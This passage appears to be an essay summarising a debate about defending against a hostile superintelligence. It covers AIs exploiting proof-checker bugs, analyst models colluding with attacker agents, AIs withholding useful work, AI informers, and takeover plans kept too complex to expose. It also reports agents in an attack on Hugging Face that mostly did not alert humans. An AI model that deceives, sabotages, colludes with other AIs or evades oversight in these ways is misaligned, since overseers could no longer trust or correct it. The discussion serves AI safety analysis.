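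In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin, Thane Ruthenis doubts that people could safely accept tools from a hostile superintelligence, even tools that came with mathematical proofs. He expects it to exploit errors in the programs that check proofs, or to design tools that people would predictably misunderstand. Defenders can reduce the first risk by checking a proof with several small programs written by different people. The second risk is more serious, because a definition can seem natural and still leave something out, as "the contents of a file" does.

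### Analysts that share the attacker's aims

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about agents that had cooperated against OpenAI might prompt it to do the same. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

This problem could be much worse with a superintelligence. Abram Demski fears that people would be getting their defences from the attacker's allies. He adds that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. If he is right, comparing two analysts' lists would give false reassurance.

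Buterin also wants people to have their own AI analysts, which could protect them from being misled by a more powerful AI. Kokotajlo answers that no trustworthy analyst would be nearly as capable as that AI. In the scenario, the leading American company's only serious rival is Chinese. That rival has been racing just as hard and its AIs are also untrustworthy, and American leaders wouldn't accept an analyst from it anyway. Anyone else who tried to build one would be starting in 2028, when the leading company's AIs might already be working to undermine them.

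Tom Davidson thinks people could expose an AI that held back useful work by comparing its ideas with those of human experts. They could then train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its hostile aims.

Lukas Finnveden rejects Kokotajlo's comparison of a company's staff, who would have to agree that their AI was sabotaging them, to a public that can't agree about OpenAI. He thinks a few nonprofits can't make OpenAI change its behaviour, but the American government and most of civil society together probably could. A company's staff have that kind of power over their own AIs, so they could make a real difference if they were united. Kokotajlo accepts this, but says he was picturing a company where the leaders trust the AI and only a few junior employees are suspicious. So they disagree partly about what the staff would believe. Evidence of sabotage would have to be clear enough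 to convince people who wanted to trust the system.

One AI might provide such evidence against another. Davidson points out that if even one group of AIs sided with humans, it could inform on the rest, and that people could promise it a reward and use the law to make that promise credible.

The attack on Hugging Face isn't encouraging on this point. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Nobody had given them a reason to report or a place to send a report, though, so Davidson's proposal remains untested.

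Finnveden expects informers to become less useful as AI improves. If two superintelligences accused each other, people probably couldn't tell which was right. Only the AIs might be able to know the decisive facts, or an accusation might rest on an argument too long and tangled for anyone to find the flaw. Davidson thinks some evidence would still be simple enough for anyone to follow, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself outside the company, or an experiment showing that it knew an answer and withheld it.

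Davidson concedes that AIs planning a takeover could foresee this and choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain. That would give them a reason to prefer a method people can't understand even when a simpler one would work better. But he also notes that limiting themselves this way would leave them with fewer plans to choose from.
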